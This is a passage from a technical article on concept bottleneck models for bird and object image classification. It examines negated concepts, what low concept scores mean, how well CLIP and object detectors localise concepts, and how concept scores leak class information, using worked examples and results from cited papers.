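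Suppose a classifier identifies a woodpecker by the rule "red head and not rosy breast", and in one image "red head" has a truth value of 0.9 and "rosy breast" 0.2. The rule's value is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. If the breast looked rosier, at 0.7, the value would fall to 0.3. Making the head redder would change nothing in either case. The absence is therefore as important as the presence, but the rule can't be divided into contributions that add up to its value.

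Rules can also express patterns that no weighted sum can. For example, males of one species might have a red head and a black throat and females neither, while birds of another species have exactly one of the two. A red head then counts for the first species if the throat is black and against it otherwise, so no single weight for "red head" works. The Deep Concept Reasoner solved an artificial task with this structure, known as XOR, and recovered the correct rules, including "not the first concept and not the second", with an error rate of at most 0.02%.

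Barbiero and colleagues report improvements of up to about 25% over other interpretable models on a standard measure of classification quality. The improvements were largest on tasks where the concept scores alone lacked information needed to determine the class. The networks that write the rules receive a long list of numbers for each concept as well as its truth value, so these tasks mainly test the benefit of that extra information and provide little evidence about the value of negation.

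The extra information also limits the explanation. The rule shows exactly how the model combined the truth values, but not why the model chose that rule for that image. Two photographs of the same species could receive opposite rules for reasons not captured by the listed concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the model's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. *LogicCBMs*, from December 2025, instead adds a logic layer after the concept scores of a bottleneck model and extracts rules for whole classes of birds.

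### Training that contrasts positive and negative concepts

In a recent training method, "negative concept" has yet another meaning. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept positive if it belongs to the description of the image's class and negative if it does not. For a woodpecker photograph, "red head" is positive and "rosy breast" is negative. The usual training method judges each concept separately. Theirs compares them by adding this penalty:

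−log [sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over positive concepts ÷ sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over all concepts]

Here s is a concept score and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences between scores affect the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a red-head score of 0.30 and a rosy-breast score of 0.20 give a penalty of 0.31. If the rosy-breast score falls to 0.10, the penalty drops to 0.13. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

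The method therefore trains the model to score a red head higher than a rosy breast in this photograph, but the penalty does not define a score that means "absent". The concept labels also come from the class, so if a branch hides the woodpecker's head, "red head" is still a positive concept and training still pushes its score up.

The final layer is an ordinary linear one, so the explanation does not show absences any more openly than before. A contrast between the scores may still make them easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues report higher accuracy than a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, both with the full training data and with 1 to 16 images per class. Their system also has a new attention mechanism and a more detailed concept list, so the result does not show how much the contrast contributed.

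### Separating nearly identical classes

People can read positive-only models without working out double negatives. Each concept listed in an explanation is something in the picture, so a user can check it by looking. This advantage is largest when each class has distinctive features.

The argument for negation is strongest when one class has all the features of another plus others. Hesse and colleagues give the example of two similar dog breeds, the Irish setter and the Sussex spaniel. A model can recognise a setter partly by the setter's own features and partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout.

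Suppose two bird species share five markings, and only species B also has an eye ring. A positive-only model without intercepts can give each shared marking a weight of 1.0 for species A and 0.9 for B, and give the eye ring a weight of 1.0 for B. A then wins by 5.0 to 4.5 when the ring is absent, and B wins by 5.5 to 5.0 when it is present. These predictions are right, but A's explanation lists five markings that B also has. A model with negation could separate the two species with the single item "no eye ring".

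Designers can get some of both advantages by adding a positive concept for the absence, such as "plain eye" or "white breast", which then requires visible evidence of its own. If a branch covers the breast in a photograph, "white breast" and "rosy breast" would ideally both score low, so a reader could tell a hidden breast from a white one.

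## Does a low concept score mean the concept is missing from the image?

A missing concept usually gets a low score, but a low score can have other causes. The NOT label marks a normalised score below zero, that is, below the training average. Srivastava and colleagues go further and take a negative value in VLG-CBM to mean that the concept is absent from the image. Whether they are right depends on where the average lies and what the concept detector responds to.

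### Below average is different from absent

Suppose a detector outputs log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no questions:

log-odds = ln (probability that the concept is present ÷ probability that it is absent)

A score of zero means the concept has a 50% probability of being present, and a positive score means it is more likely present than absent. For example, one photograph might have scores for two concepts: a pointed beak, which most birds in the collection have, and a crest, which few have.

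| Concept | Training average | Score for the photograph | Probability of presence | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed beak | +2 | +1 | 73% | NOT pointed beak |
| Crest | −4 | −2 | 12% | crest |

Both labels contradict the detector. The beak is probably there even though its score is lower than usual, and the crest is probably missing even though its score is higher than usual. This happens whenever a score lies between zero and the training average. Only the word NOT is wrong, because the contributions are still correct as comparisons with an average photograph.

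The sign works well if the scores fall into two tight groups, one for images with the concept and one for images without it, because the average then lies between them. Real scores vary within each group. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 4 points apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages would misjudge only 2.3% of each group, but the training average is halfway only if half of the training images have the concept.

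| Images with the concept | Images without it that score above average | Images with it that score below average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 34% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | 48% |

For a rare concept, the NOT label is therefore nearly always right, but an above-average score is poor evidence that the concept is present. When 1% of images contain the concept, about 98% of those with above-average scores lack it. The size of the score is a better guide than its sign. Here, an image with the concept typically has a normalised score of about +3.7, and few images without it exceed +2. Most concepts on a long list of bird features are rare, so weak positive items deserve more suspicion than NOT items. For common concepts, NOT items deserve more suspicion than weak positive ones.

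Checking the sign of the raw score instead would not always solve the problem. VLG-CBM's detector is trained on yes-or-no labels, so its raw scores resemble log-odds. But Srivastava and colleagues also rescale the training loss because positive examples are scarce. If each positive example counted ten times, a well-trained detector would overstate the odds tenfold, and a raw score of zero would mean a 9% probability that the concept is present. CLIP similarities are not probabilities, so no particular similarity separates present from absent.

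A chart could reserve NOT for concepts with a low probability, but this requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 73% of the images with a score of 73% should have the concept. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) get closer to this with a small number of expert labels. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, to extend the experts' labels to nearby images in the vector space of a model such as CLIP. With as little as 1% of the data labelled by experts, the resulting concepts were more accurate and better calibrated than those of models that relied on machine-made labels alone.

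### Absent, hidden, out of frame or undetected

Even a clearly low score has several possible causes. Take a low score for "a rosy breast":

| Cause | Is the breast visible? | Is the breast rosy? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | No |
| Hidden from view | No, a branch covers it | The picture does not show |
| Out of frame | No, the picture shows only the head | The picture does not show |
| Undetected | Yes | Yes, but the detector misses it |

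The low score is evidence about the species only in the case described in the first row. In the woodpecker example, a normalised score of −1.5 for the rosy breast adds 0.9 to the woodpecker's score and subtracts 1.2 from the house finch's. If a branch covers the breast and the detector gives the same −1.5, the woodpecker gains 2.1 points on the finch because of the branch, even though the bird could still be a finch with a rosy breast.

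A hidden breast should ideally leave the comparison between species unchanged. In a model with normalised scores, a score of zero does this because it contributes nothing for any species. But a detector trained only to find visible rosy breasts isn't trained to distinguish a white breast from a covered one. It would need separate information about whether the breast is in view. CUB could supply some of this, since it includes the locations of 15 body parts in its photographs.

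### What CUB's labels teach about hidden parts

Standard training on CUB can cause the opposite error, a high score for a part that isn't visible in the photograph. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote that gives all photographs of a species the same 112 concept labels. With 200 species, there are at most 200 combinations of labels, and someone who knows the species can fill in every label without looking at the photograph.

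Suppose that a photograph of a crow cuts off the tail. Its label is still "black tail". The usual training penalty for a concept labelled present is

−ln (predicted probability of the concept)

When a crow's tail is out of view, a model that gives "black tail" a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69, while one that recognises the crow from its head and gives 99% gets a penalty of 0.01. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring the tail from the head. No crow photograph is labelled "no black tail", so nothing in the data discourages this inference.

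The same vote sets the labels of the test photographs, so such guesses also count as correct there. A model that often infers parts from the species could therefore still have the concept error of about 3% that Koh and colleagues reported. In the earlier example, the red head behind the branch had a normalised score of −1.0. If the wings were enough to recognise the species, a model trained on majority labels might still give it +2.0, and the chart would list a red head that is not visible in the photograph.

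### Do concept scores depend on the right part of the picture?

Researchers can test for such guesses by covering a part and checking whether its concept score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out the area around one body part and measured the average change in the predicted value of that part's concepts. They then blacked out unrelated parts for comparison. They ran the same test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls, and on artificial pictures of triangles and squares.

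| Model and images | Change after covering the relevant part | Change after covering an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free model, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck model, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Standard bottleneck model, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On CUB, covering the relevant part of the bird affected the model's concept predictions hardly more than covering another part. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had blacked out. On the artificial pictures, where the shape in one place gives no information about the shapes elsewhere, the model relied mostly on the relevant place. This suggests that correlations between concepts explain much of the model's reliance on irrelevant parts in CUB.

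Correlations are only part of the explanation. Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes to the pixels outside the relevant area of the artificial pictures. These changes shifted the concept predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by as much as 1.0 in the deepest networks, even though those pixels carried no information about the concept. The altered pictures are unlike anything in a normal collection, so the covering test is a better guide to ordinary use.

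A theorem in the same paper shows how well a model can predict a part without looking at it. Suppose that s clues about the tail colour are available from other concepts. Each clue gives the right colour with an error rate of at most α, and each appears in at least a share β of the images. A predictor that uses only these clues can then reach an error rate of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

If the clues are independent, the second term is the probability that no clue appears. With ten clues, an α of 5% and a β of 30%, the limit is 5% + 2.8% = 7.8%. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model examines the tail.

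In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) made a heatmap for each concept, drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around its most important point, and checked whether the box contained the correct body part. Across eight underlying networks, it did in 11.7% to 26.2% of cases for the standard bottleneck model and 12.0% to 32.3% for the Label-free model. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, the box would cover about 16% of the image. A randomly placed box would then contain the correct part roughly 16% of the time, so the lowest percentages would be no better than chance.

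In one example, the heatmap for "gray forehead" highlighted the underside of the bird. Removing the head from the picture lowered the predicted probability of a gray forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which mixes information from the whole image before the model computes its concept scores. Their model first compares separate regions with learned prototypes of body parts. A training penalty makes concepts about the same part use the same region and concepts about different parts use different regions. The box then contained the right part in 42.4% to 70.5% of cases, and the model classified birds at least as accurately as the standard model.

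The comparison isn't entirely even, because the older models' heatmaps come from a separate method, Grad-CAM++, while the new model produces its own. A test in which the researchers blanked out the relevant regions partly addresses this objection. Concept accuracy fell much more in their full model than in a simpler version of it, as it should if the full model relies on those regions.

### How well CLIP detects concepts

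Models that use CLIP avoid the majority vote but depend on CLIP's ability to recognise fine details. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's concept scores with human labels on three datasets and also trained a linear classifier on the scores.

| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
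| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.43% | 75.84% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.02% | 90.14% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.85% | 95.63% |

On CUB, the classifier identified the right species in three quarters of images, although most of the concept scores that supported its decisions were inaccurate. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a mostly red bird might get a high score for "a red beak" even if its beak was another colour.

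The 24% should not be compared with the 3% error of Koh and colleagues. An error rate for yes-or-no labels includes every concept correctly marked absent, so a model that always answered "no" would have a low error rate on a list of rare concepts. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses Selvaraj and colleagues' model for comparison, defines concept accuracy more strictly. If a picture has 30 of the 312 concepts, it counts how many of the 30 highest-scoring concepts are present. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

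Selvaraj and colleagues improved the scores by adding a trainable layer to CLIP and labelling the concepts in a few images per class. Concept accuracy on CUB rose to 63.53% and class accuracy to 81.45%. But their training method also makes concept scores more similar for images of the same species and less similar for images of different species. This spreads the few labels across many images, though it may encourage the model to give a hidden part the score typical of the species, much as the majority vote does.

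In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether CLIP responds to a visible part or to the kind of object that normally has it. They chose one class strongly linked to a concept and another without that concept, then compared CLIP's average similarity to the concept's name across three sets of images.

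| Dataset | Linked class, concept visible | Linked class, concept not visible | Other class, no concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

The scores clearly separate the two classes but depend little on whether the concept is visible. In repeated random samples from CUB, the images where the part was not visible had the higher average score half the time, as expected by chance. On the other two datasets, this happened 40% of the time. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this error concept hallucination, because CLIP infers the concept from its surroundings.

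One weakness of the test is that images in which a part is not visible include more close-ups, which may raise the similarity for other reasons. Many of the "absent" parts are probably just out of frame, so the test does not show how CLIP would respond to a bird that lacks the part. A low CLIP score is poor evidence that a particular part is out of sight, though it may still be reasonable evidence that the bird belongs to a different kind.

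Their correction, CHILI, uses the fact that the similarity is mostly a sum of terms from CLIP's image network, one for each small patch of the picture and each attention head. An attention head is a component that gathers information from selected patches. The researchers took images in which people had outlined the concepts and measured how well each head's active area overlapped with the right outline. CHILI gives more weight to the heads that overlap well and treats the rest of the sum as context.

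CHILI improved detection modestly, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the visible concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI. On CUB it rose from 0.485 to 0.533, so even after the correction, CLIP was barely better than guessing at whether a bird's part was visible. Bottleneck models built on the corrected scores lost less than one percentage point of class accuracy on each dataset.

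### CLIP and phrases that contain "no"

CLIP handles phrases like "a bird without a rosy breast" badly, so comparing the photograph with such a phrase is a poor way to check a NOT item. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In one task, a model has to choose the correct description of a picture from four options, some of which state what the picture does not contain.

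On multiple-choice questions about pictures from VOC2007, a collection of everyday objects, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer named something present, but only 3% when it named something absent. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers found that CLIP-type models often place "a dog" and "no dog" at nearly the same point in their vector space. Larger versions did no better. Further training on millions of synthetic captions containing negation raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%.

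*NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on questions with negation and also found significant limitations. Performance first fell and then rose as model size increased.

This weakness matters when the concept itself contains a negation. A designer who wants to represent a missing eye ring should avoid the phrase "no eye ring", because CLIP might give it a high score when the ring is there. "A plain eye" avoids the negation, though CLIP may still struggle with such a small detail. The weakness does not directly affect the NOT labels on the Label-free model's charts, because CLIP only compares the picture with a phrase such as "a rosy breast", and the program adds NOT afterwards.

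### Training on detected objects

VLG-CBM's yes-or-no labels come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes the phrases listed for a photograph's species and draws boxes around the parts of the image that match them. Srivastava and colleagues keep the boxes with confidence above 0.15 and label their concepts present. They drop concepts that never get a box, which removes many that no picture could show, such as a bird's song.

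The concept layer then learns to predict these labels from the whole picture. For some training examples, the program crops the photograph to a single box and labels only that box's concept as present. A crop of a red head thus trains the model to recognise the head without the rest of the woodpecker.

This method has a clear advantage over the majority vote because it can label two photographs of the same species differently. If a branch hides the head and the detector finds no red head, the label is "absent". Training therefore encourages the model to use the head itself instead of guessing from the wings. The model still learns to treat a hidden red head the same as no red head, since both are labeled "absent".

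The labels are also imperfect. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.97 for the detector's labels. The detector found nearly all the concepts that human labellers had marked, but more than a quarter of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.20 lowered recall to 0.87 without improving precision.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-made labels with human ones on three datasets: one of birds, CelebA (where the concepts are features of faces), and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with coloured objects). Each cell gives the average precision, then the recall.

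| Source of labels | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.64 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.13 |

The detector's precision on CUB is much higher here than in Srivastava and colleagues' own test. The choice of phrases may explain the difference. If the detector looks only for concepts that are true of the species, and the human labels come from a majority vote, every box counts as correct. Grounding DINO did well on birds but was no better than CLIP overall on the other two datasets.

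Debole and colleagues also tested the concept scores of the finished models. On CUB, VLG-CBM had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for a bottleneck model trained on human labels. The Label-free model had an AUC of 0.25, which is hard to interpret. Because this is so far below 0.5, reversing the model's scores would give a fairly good detector, so something other than poor detection probably affected the figure.

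VLG-CBM uses bounding boxes only during training. When it classifies an image, its concept layer receives features of the whole image, and nothing forces it to rely on the region that contains the concept. Srivastava and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds, which places CUB birds on new backgrounds. Its accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, and an ordinary network's fell from 76.70% to the same 69.83%. Object labels therefore had not removed the model's dependence on the background.

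### Models that show where a concept is

Two newer models compute a map for each concept and use the maps in the prediction. One is SALF-CBM, the red-circle model of Benou and Riklin Raviv, which divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid. In a test on 4,276 ImageNet pictures, its maps correctly labeled 76.9% of pixels as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six heatmap methods. But these maps were for whole objects such as "goose", so the test does not show that the model can find a goose's beak, and such a coarse grid would make small parts hard to locate.

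Benou and Riklin Raviv also showed 25 people the five highest-scoring pictures for each of several concepts. The participants rated their model's concept names better than automatically assigned names for an ordinary network's units. This supports the names only for high scores. If the five highest-scoring pictures for "a red head" all show red heads, a high score is probably reliable, but the low-scoring pictures could still include many red heads that the model missed. To validate NOT items, researchers would have to show people low-scoring pictures as well.

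SL-CBM learns from human concept labels and produces a map for each concept as part of its prediction. On the everyday pictures of RIVAL, Zhang and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 85.7% for Selvaraj and colleagues' model. The maps themselves improved less clearly. The overlap between the map and the true area, as a share of everything that either one covers, was 16.2% for SL-CBM and 17.1% for the older model. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the share of the highlighted area that lay on the concept, SL-CBM led by 44.6% to 39.3%. Its maps are therefore more precise but miss much of the concept. (All four figures also include a reduction for misclassified images.)

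With a map, a reader can easily check a positive item such as "a red head" by seeing whether the highlighted area contains one. A NOT item is harder to check, because the map for "a rosy breast" may be weak everywhere whether the breast is white, hidden or out of frame. SALF-CBM's normalised scores for each picture are also still relative to the training average.

SALF-CBM also lets a user select an area of the picture and see which concepts have the strongest total response there. For a doubtful NOT item, the user could select the place where the breast should be. "White feathers" at the top of the list would support the conclusion that the concept is absent, while "leaves" would suggest that something is blocking the view.

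Benou and Riklin Raviv used this feature to trace an undetected concept. Their model had mistaken a traffic light for a parking meter. In the area of the traffic light, the model's strongest concepts were about signs, and "a flashing light" was not among the top five. They raised the map values for that concept and for "the ability to change color" in the selected area, and the model then predicted a traffic light.

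## Can concept scores carry information that their names do not describe?

A detector can be right about whether a concept is in the image and still produce a misleading score, because the exact value may also depend on other things. Researchers call it leakage when the final layer uses this extra information to help predict the class and the explanation lists it under the concept's name.

Suppose species A and B both have yellow feet, which every photograph shows clearly. The normalised score for "yellow feet" is 2.2 for species A and 1.8 for species B, perhaps because the detector also responds to the shape of the body. In the final layer, species A has an intercept of −10 and a weight of 5 for this concept. Species B always has a class score of 0.

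| Photograph | Score for "yellow feet" | Contribution to species A | Class score of species A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2.2 | +11 | +1 | Species A |
| Species B | 1.8 | +9 | −1 | Species B |

The model identifies both birds, and +11 is the correct product of weight and score. But a reader of the first chart would conclude that yellow feet distinguish species A, even though species B has them too. The prediction depends on a difference of 0.4 between two scores that both indicate "yellow feet".

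NOT items can mislead in the same way. Suppose now that neither species has yellow feet, and the "yellow feet" scores are −0.7 for photographs of species A and −0.3 for photographs of species B. With a weight of −5 and an intercept of −2.5, the class score for species A is +1 on photographs of species A and −1 on photographs of species B. The chart for that class shows "NOT yellow feet" in both cases, with +3.5 for species A and +1.5 for species B, although neither species has yellower feet than the other.

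The risk of leakage depends on how much the scores vary among images without the concept. If these scores lie close together, the final layer needs a large weight to use their differences, and the sparsity penalty discourages large weights. CLIP similarities vary continuously, so a model trained to match them allows more of this kind of leakage.

### Why training permits leakage

Training requires a score to predict its concept, but usually nothing prevents the score from also carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score could in principle encode the entire image and still predict its concept.

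Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both. If the first stage gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, the second stage can tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities.

Such a code raises the usual concept penalty very little. Lowering the probability of "tail" from 99% to 97% in a cat photograph adds 0.02. Recognising the cat instead of guessing between two equally likely animals lowers the class penalty by up to 0.69. When the two stages train together, the code therefore reduces the total penalty unless concept errors have a very high weight.

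### Early demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe, using knee x-rays. The task was to predict the severity of osteoarthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. They trained models with only one concept and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value.

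The predictor given the true value of one concept had a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80 in predicting severity, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Their score therefore contained more information about severity than the concept itself. With all ten concepts, joint training reduced the error only to 0.42, so the other nine added little. Models with separately trained stages had errors closer to those of the predictor given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the extra information to joint training.

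But separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used pictures of handwritten digits and removed every 4 and 5. They trained a first stage to detect two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and then a second stage to predict from those scores whether the digit was odd or even. Neither concept was present in any picture, so the true concept labels were useless for the task. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

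Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and this resemblance helps separate odd digits from even ones. All the useful information came from differences between scores for absent concepts, as in the second yellow-feet example.

Another experiment used data with three independent yes-or-no properties, and the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The model had concept scores for only two of them. Someone who knows the true values of those two can be right 75% of the time, because the answer is certain when they match and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when they differ. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% accuracy in most settings. Each of their two scores also predicted the missing third property, with an AUC of about 0.75.

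In an extreme case on CUB, Havasi and colleagues gave concept errors only a hundredth of the weight of class errors. The model identified the species of 82.1% of birds but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of images. With equal weights, the figures were 75.4% and 47.7%. Getting every concept right is a strict test, since 112 independent concepts with 97% accuracy each would all be right in only 3% of images. Even so, the fall from 47.7% to 0.1% while species accuracy rose means the scores no longer worked mainly as concept detectors.

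### Random concepts can support an accurate classifier

Srivastava and colleagues prove that a concept layer can support good predictions even if its concepts mean nothing. Suppose an image network outputs d features, written z, and a layer turns them into k concept scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, with random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let w·z + b be the class score of any linear classifier built directly on the features. The best linear classifier built on the random concept scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

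V × (1 − k ÷ d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d

0 if k is at least d

Here V is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector w. The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts. The match is exact once there are as many random concepts as features.

A case with two features shows why. Suppose the ideal class score is z₁ − z₂, and the random concepts are

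c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂

c₂ = z₁ + z₂

The final layer can recover the ideal score exactly as 2c₁ − 3c₂.

With fewer concepts than features, the final layer can only use weight vectors that are combinations of the k random directions. At best, it can keep the part of w that lies in the space they span. Because the directions are random, this part contains k ÷ d of the squared length of w on average, and the rest is lost. For example, two random directions in three dimensions span a plane, which captures two thirds of the squared length on average. The factor V limits how much the lost part can affect the class score.

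The same linear structure let the models of Tapli and colleagues classify images with random strings as concept names. The theorem means that good accuracy is not evidence of meaningful concepts, at least when both layers are linear and the final layer can use many concepts. It does not prove that any particular trained model leaks.

### Accuracy with five weights per class

The proof allows the final layer to use every concept for every class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at a fixed NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class. On CIFAR-10, random concepts came close to the best accuracy at a high NEC. As the NEC fell, their accuracy dropped quickly, while the accuracy of VLG-CBM hardly changed.

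At an NEC of 5, the results on larger datasets were as follows:

| Concept layer | CUB, ResNet-18 | CUB, CLIP's image network | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.91% | 25.37% | 41.49% |
| Label-free | 53.51% | 31.35% | 60.30% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 60.38% | 73.15% |

In the first column, random directions score 15 percentage points higher than the Label-free model's named concepts and come within 8 points of the ordinary network, which reaches 76.70% without any concepts. Five weights per class are evidently enough to identify most of the 200 species from meaningless numbers.

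The choice of directions helps explain this. The random layer has 512 directions, and training can pick the five that suit each species best, out of about 288 billion possible sets. If the average scores of the species follow a normal distribution along each direction, a given species is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on about six of the 512 directions, and few other species are that extreme on the same ones. NEC counts the weights a class uses, but not the directions that training could choose from.

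The underlying network also matters. Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the CUB species, so its features separate the species well, and even random mixtures of those features partly separate them. With CLIP's more general features, random concepts reached only 25.37% and fell behind the Label-free model. Prior training on the classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet network had it too, and there the named concepts easily outperformed random ones. The Label-free model has thousands of concepts available for ImageNet, compared with about 200 for birds, and CLIP recognises everyday objects better than the parts of a bird.

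The Label-free model may score low on CUB because its concept scores have to follow CLIP's similarities to a list of phrases, many of them near-synonyms, which leaves less information about the species than 512 unrelated directions do. Its low score therefore does not mean that it leaks more than the random layer. The comparison does show that a score of 53.51%, or even 68.91%, is not evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful.

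VLG-CBM beats the random layer by 6.9 points at an NEC of 5 and by 2.4 points on average over NECs from 5 to 30. Some of that lead may come from better concepts. But the object detector that produces VLG-CBM's training labels searches each image only for the phrases listed for that image's species, so a concept's score could partly measure whether the image shows one of the species whose phrases include that concept.

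A low NEC therefore limits leakage without preventing it, because it restricts how many scores a class can use but not how much information each score carries. The knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues leaked even though they had only one concept.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the class that the scores add to the true concept labels:

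leakage = H(class | true concepts) − H(class | true concepts and scores)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the class, here measured in bits. In the first yellow-feet example, someone who knows only that the feet are yellow has two equally likely species to choose between, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Makonnen and colleagues estimated the two quantities by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts together with the scores. They tested the method on artificial data with known levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true level, but they depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) worked best, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the true quantity cannot be negative. In a small further test with trained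 bottleneck models on artificial data, leakage fell as training gave more weight to concept errors.

The measure cannot detect leakage on the standard version of CUB. Havasi and colleagues found that the 112 majority-vote labels already contain all the information about the species that is in the photograph. Scores computed from the photograph cannot add to that information, so the measured leakage is zero even if the score for "yellow feet" alone identifies the species.

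*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage for individual concepts. A concept's score has task leakage if it carries more information about the class than the concept's true label does, and inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about another concept than that label does.

For example, if 10% of 200 equally common species have yellow feet, the true "yellow feet" label carries 0.47 bits of information about the species. Identifying the species takes 7.6 bits. A "yellow feet" score that carried 2 bits would have about 1.5 bits of task leakage. This definition suits a per-concept explanation better because it shows which concepts have misleading names. Researchers can only estimate both forms of leakage for real scores.

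### Binary concepts and side channels

The simplest remedy is to pass only "present" or "absent" to the second stage. Both birds in the first yellow-feet example would then have the same value, so the model could not tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this effect on artificial datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the class. Accuracy was high with exact scores but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, with binary concepts.

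On CUB, Havasi and colleagues trained the second stage of their binary models on true concept labels, so it could not learn to use extra information in the first stage's probabilities. They also tried predicting the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This lets the model learn, for instance, that fur and scales do not occur together.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
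|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, stages trained separately on true labels | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Exact scores, stages trained together | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Binary concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Binary concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The jointly trained model in the second row weights concept errors one tenth as much as class errors. The sequential binary model nearly matches its species accuracy and gets the whole list of concepts right far more often. Replacing predicted concepts with correct ones improved the binary models but made the jointly trained models worse, because it erased the leaked information.

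The two percentages in the last row are almost equal, as they would be if the model recognised the species and then filled in that species' majority-vote labels. So although binary concepts stop the exact score from carrying extra information, the model may still predict "yellow feet" without using the feet.

A long enough list of meaningless binary concepts can also classify images. Mahinpei and colleagues created such concepts by dividing the space of pixel values with random planes and labeling each digit image yes or no according to which side of each plane it fell on. With 100 of these concepts, a model correctly classified digits as odd or even 78% of the time using binary values and 92% using exact scores.

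Binary concepts have drawbacks too. Training took about 53 minutes for the models with exact scores, 2.1 hours for the binary model and 4.6 hours for the sequential version. The binary models also use a small neural network as their second stage and average the prediction over 200 random draws of the concepts. Their class scores are not plain sums of weight times score, so a signed list would need a separate method such as Shapley values.

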